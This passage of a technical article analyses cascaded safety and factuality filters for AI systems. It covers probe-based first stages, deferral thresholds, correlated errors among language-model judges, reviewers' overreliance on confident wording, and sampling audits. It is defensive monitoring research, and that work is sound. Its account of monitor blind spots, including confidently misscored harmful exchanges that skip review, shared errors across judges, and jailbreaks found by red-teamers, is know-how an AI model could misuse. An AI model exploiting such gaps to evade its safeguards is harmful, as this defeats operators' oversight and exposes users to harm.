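| Threshold | Decided by the first stage | Accuracy on those videos | Errors out of reach, as a share of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 13.9% |
| 0.6 | 92.6% | 87.1% | 11.9% |
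| 0.7 | 86.0% | 88.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 91.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 94.9% | 3.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 let the second stage reconsider many more of the first stage's errors, amounting to 8.5% of all videos. Yet average accuracy over the categories stayed between 82.0% and 82.9%. The average time per video rose from 0.41 to 1.7 seconds. The second stage evidently made about as many mistakes on the extra videos as the first stage had.

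One likely reason is that the stages are not independent. The probe uses activations from the model that later does the reasoning, and that model also receives the probe's scores. On the test set, the second stage averaged 69.7% accuracy without the scores and captions and 76.7% with them, while the probe alone averaged 73.1%. The scores help, but they can also lead the second stage to repeat the probe's mistakes. In one example from Nahin and colleagues, the model changed its verdict from "safe" to "misinformation" after receiving probe scores that favoured misinformation by 0.641 to 0.358. The new verdict was correct, but a wrong score could have influenced the model in the same way.

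The gain on the test set came with more false alarms. The full cascade found 76.4% of the misinformation, compared with 52.0% for the probe alone, but it recognised only 79.5% of the safe videos, compared with 87.6% for the probe. That is about 30 false alarms among 145 safe videos instead of 18. An average that counts every category equally does not show how much this would matter on a site where nearly all videos are safe.

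The thresholds may also work less well on new videos. Nahin and colleagues used the validation set to choose which training examples to keep, and the probe's average accuracy was nine points lower on the test set. An operator should redo the table with videos that were not used to build the filter.

### A cascade that defers only what looks suspicious

SafeLens defers whenever the probe is unsure, whichever category it favours. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the first stage allows exchanges with low scores and sends all others to the second stage, however high their scores. Because the first stage never blocks an exchange by itself, its false alarms use extra computation but do not by themselves cause refusals.

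A weak first stage is tolerable when a second stage checks what it flags, because the first stage can then flag more traffic. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. A weak classifier might catch 50 of them if it may flag only 0.05% of traffic, and 98 if it may flag 5.5%. At 5.5%, the second stage has to examine 55,000 exchanges, but users notice only the ones it refuses. If the second classifier would catch 90 of the 100 by itself, the two stages together catch at least 88, because the first stage missed only two.

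Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models, the first using about a third as much compute as the second. They set the first model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second model. If the second model uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units on average, and the first model accounts for 77% of that.

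The final system replaces the first model with a linear probe on the chatbot's activations, which takes almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the system uses roughly 0.055 units of compute, an eightfold reduction. The refusal rate was 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

The second stage does not simply overrule the first. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the log-odds of harm from both:

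$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2, a score of 0.77. The classifier alone would have given 0.27. Averaging helps if the two make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and took less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which makes the combinations look better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

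There is less evidence that the weak first stage misses little harmful content. Paid attackers found five serious failures in 569,000 attempts on the cascade of two language models, and two in 226,000 attempts on an earlier single classifier. Both rates are about 0.009 per thousand. However, these counts are small, and the cascade used newer models, which could have made up for some of what the first stage missed. Experts outside the paid programme found general ways around the cascade, though this took substantial effort.

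The second stage in this design can correct the first stage's false alarms, but it never receives harmful exchanges that the probe scores low, so the gap between confidence and correctness remains for those. Another way to narrow the gap is to give the first stage an easier task. OpenAI's cascade for biological risks, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, starts with a classifier that checks only whether the text is about biology. A disguised request might look harmless but still be recognisably about biology.

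### When a second opinion adds information

A low first-stage score is a good reason to pass a case to the second stage only if the second stage is likely to do better. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that deferring the least confident cases is the best rule if and only if ordering cases from least to most confident also orders them from the second model's largest advantage over the first to its smallest.

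For example, suppose a two-stage filter receives ambiguous insults, on which even the labelers disagree, and long coded conversations. Both of its models classify 60% of the insults correctly. On the conversations, the first model is right 75% of the time and the second 95%. If the filter defers the cases where the first model is least confident, it sends the insults to the second model first and gains no accuracy, although deferring the conversations would raise accuracy on them by 20 percentage points. The 2023 paper lists such noisy labels and distribution shift among the ways this rule can fail. An operator with labeled results from both stages can instead train a small model to predict where the second stage will correct the first.

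Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how much second opinions add. For the first stage, they used two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. For the second, they used fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All of the models judged 5,003 human-labeled cases, deciding, for example, whether an essay or a chatbot's reply met a stated criterion.

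The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models but mostly repeated their mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A cascade never passes such errors to the language models, but doing so here would have corrected few of them.

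The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. With more expensive language models as the second stage, the largest gain was 1.7 points. Cascades still saved money, since the cheap first stage could decide many cases as well as the second.

Some of these shared errors may not be true model errors. On the criteria with a rating scale, the models agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or different interpretations of the ratings could produce this pattern. None of the tests covered blocking harmful text, so the operator of a harm filter should measure how much the models' errors overlap on labeled messages from live traffic.

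### How much models' errors overlap

Sánchez's document-search audit compared errors across companies by calculating the correlation $\varphi$ between the errors of each pair of the six flagship models, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both models fail on exactly the same questions. The average was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional regrading. Among failed questions, the share that at least four of the six models got wrong fell from 47% to 14%. The errors overlapped under both gradings, but 41 questions are too few, and the grading too uncertain, to say by how much.

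Even a moderate correlation weakens a second filter considerably. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages, and the operator blocks whatever either one flags. A message gets through if both miss it, which happens with probability

$$p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the miss rate. With independent errors, 1% of harmful messages get through. At a correlation of 0.21, 2.9% do, and at 0.43, 4.9% do.

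Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models. They examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys, which would mislead unrelated models too.

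Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Buying the second stage from another vendor therefore helps only partly. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models overstated their accuracy, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. An operator who uses a language model to grade a factuality filter can therefore underestimate the filter's error rate.

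Panels of several models run into the same problem. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, averaging their verdicts removes only as much random error as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges, however large.

Three studies measured this correlation among language models used as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied a panel of ten and found that the correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including ones from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items.

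| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The last figure in the table comes from applying the formula to the reported correlation. In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A filter that treated unanimous verdicts as certain would have treated all 51 wrong verdicts as certain. Panels can still help, since the one in SynthAVE did better than any of its members. Its members' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

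### People as the second stage

Human reviewers may notice what every model misses, but they can review only a small part of the traffic. At one minute per exchange, reviewing the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates would take more than 900 hours per million exchanges, while reviewing the 0.05% that the full cascade refuses would take about eight hours. In a large service, people can therefore review only the exchanges that remain after an automatic second stage.

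Reviewers can also give too much weight to confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each of the three languages. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They never saw the rest of the answer, so the study isolates the effect of the wording.

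The researchers then compared this reliance with how often strongly worded answers were wrong. They measured the error rates on a separate multiple-choice test.

| Language | People relied on strongly worded answers | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 38% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 63% |
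| German | 62% | 15% | 77% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 70% |

People relied on answers that expressed no level of confidence even more often than on answers that expressed strong confidence. Removing phrases like "I'm certain" from a model's answers would therefore not make readers more careful. Participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is more common in ordinary Japanese. An operator who tests a warning phrase on English-speaking reviewers can't assume it works equally well in another language.

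Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two rates to estimate how often people would accept a strongly worded wrong answer. The estimates averaged nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. They are rough, since the reliance and error rates come from different questions and the models date from 2024. The participants were also not trained reviewers with a policy to apply and time to check.

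The study gives a reason to hide the model's confidence from reviewers at first, though it didn't test what they should see. Reviewers of harmful content need the full exchange and the policy rule that may apply, while reviewers of factual claims need each claim next to the passage that should support it. Both should record a verdict before seeing the filter's score to help keep their judgment independent, just as SafeLens's second stage might be more independent without the probe's scores. When Sánchez checked his own grading program, he similarly hid its verdicts until he had recorded his own.

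The operator should also slip some cases with known answers into the queue. If only one in several hundred escalated messages is harmful, reviewers may get used to pressing "safe", and the known cases show how often they miss a harmful message.

### Checks that do not use the model's confidence

An outside check can find a confident error because it compares the answer with something other than the model's own judgement. The available checks depend on the kind of claim.

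When an answer is based on documents, the operator can trace each claim to its source. The system splits the answer into claims and attaches a file and a location to each one. A person or another program then opens the passage and decides whether it supports the claim. Sánchez calls a link that someone else can check a "receipt", as opposed to a citation, which the model may have made up. The checker must be able to open the document and run any software that produced the link.

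Checking is usually less work than searching. In Sánchez's folder of mixed documents, the models used an average of 16 to 26 tool calls per question, but each answer depended on only two to five linked facts. But a long report may contain hundreds of claims. If a language model does the checking, its errors may overlap with the first model's, although comparing one claim with one passage is a narrower task than answering the question.

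The source may also be out of date. If a fund has replaced its investment rules, a link to the old version will pass the check unless someone looks for a newer one. Tracing identifies the sources behind an answer but does not reveal what the model overlooked. Sánchez recommends the method but did not test whether it reduces errors.

For code and calculations, the operator can run the program and compare its output with known results. This requires an isolated environment, because the code might delete files or contact other systems, and someone has to write the tests. Tests reveal only the errors they trigger. If the model also writes the tests, the same mistake can appear in both the program and the tests. For example, a model that wrongly counts both the first and last day of a loan will probably write tests that use the same wrong total. Running the code also cannot replace a harm filter,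 because code for a cyberattack can pass all its tests.

The most general check is to review a random sample of the messages the filter let through, including those that scored close to 0. Without this sample, the operator labels only the deferred cases, so neither the error statistics nor later retraining will reflect errors that never reached the second stage.

Audits work well for factuality filters because wrong answers are common. If 20% of answers are wrong and the filter catches 90% of them while withholding 1% of the right ones, about 2.5% of the released answers are still wrong. A sample of 1,000 released answers would contain about 25 wrong ones, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly 1.6% and 3.7%.

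The same method is of little use when harm is rare. If 100 in a million exchanges are harmful and the filter misses 10 of them, a random sample of 10,000 passed exchanges has only about a 10% chance of containing even one. Reading the sample at a minute per exchange takes 167 hours. Finding no harmful exchanges would show, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.03% of passed exchanges are harmful, or 300 in a million. Since only 100 in a million were harmful before filtering, a filter that caught nothing could easily pass this audit.

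An operator can improve the odds of finding harmful messages by sampling more heavily where harm is more likely, such as just below the threshold or on dangerous topics, and then weighting the results to match the traffic. If reviewers read one in ten messages just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, each harmful message they find in the second group represents about 1,000 in the traffic. That makes the estimate very uncertain, but leaving out the second group would exclude the harmful messages that the filter confidently scored as safe.

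Another shortcut is to run a second model on the passed traffic and review only the cases where it disagrees with the filter. This saves a lot of reading, but it can't find errors that both models make. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, comparing Jev with a single language model would have exposed only about 4% of Jev's most confident errors.
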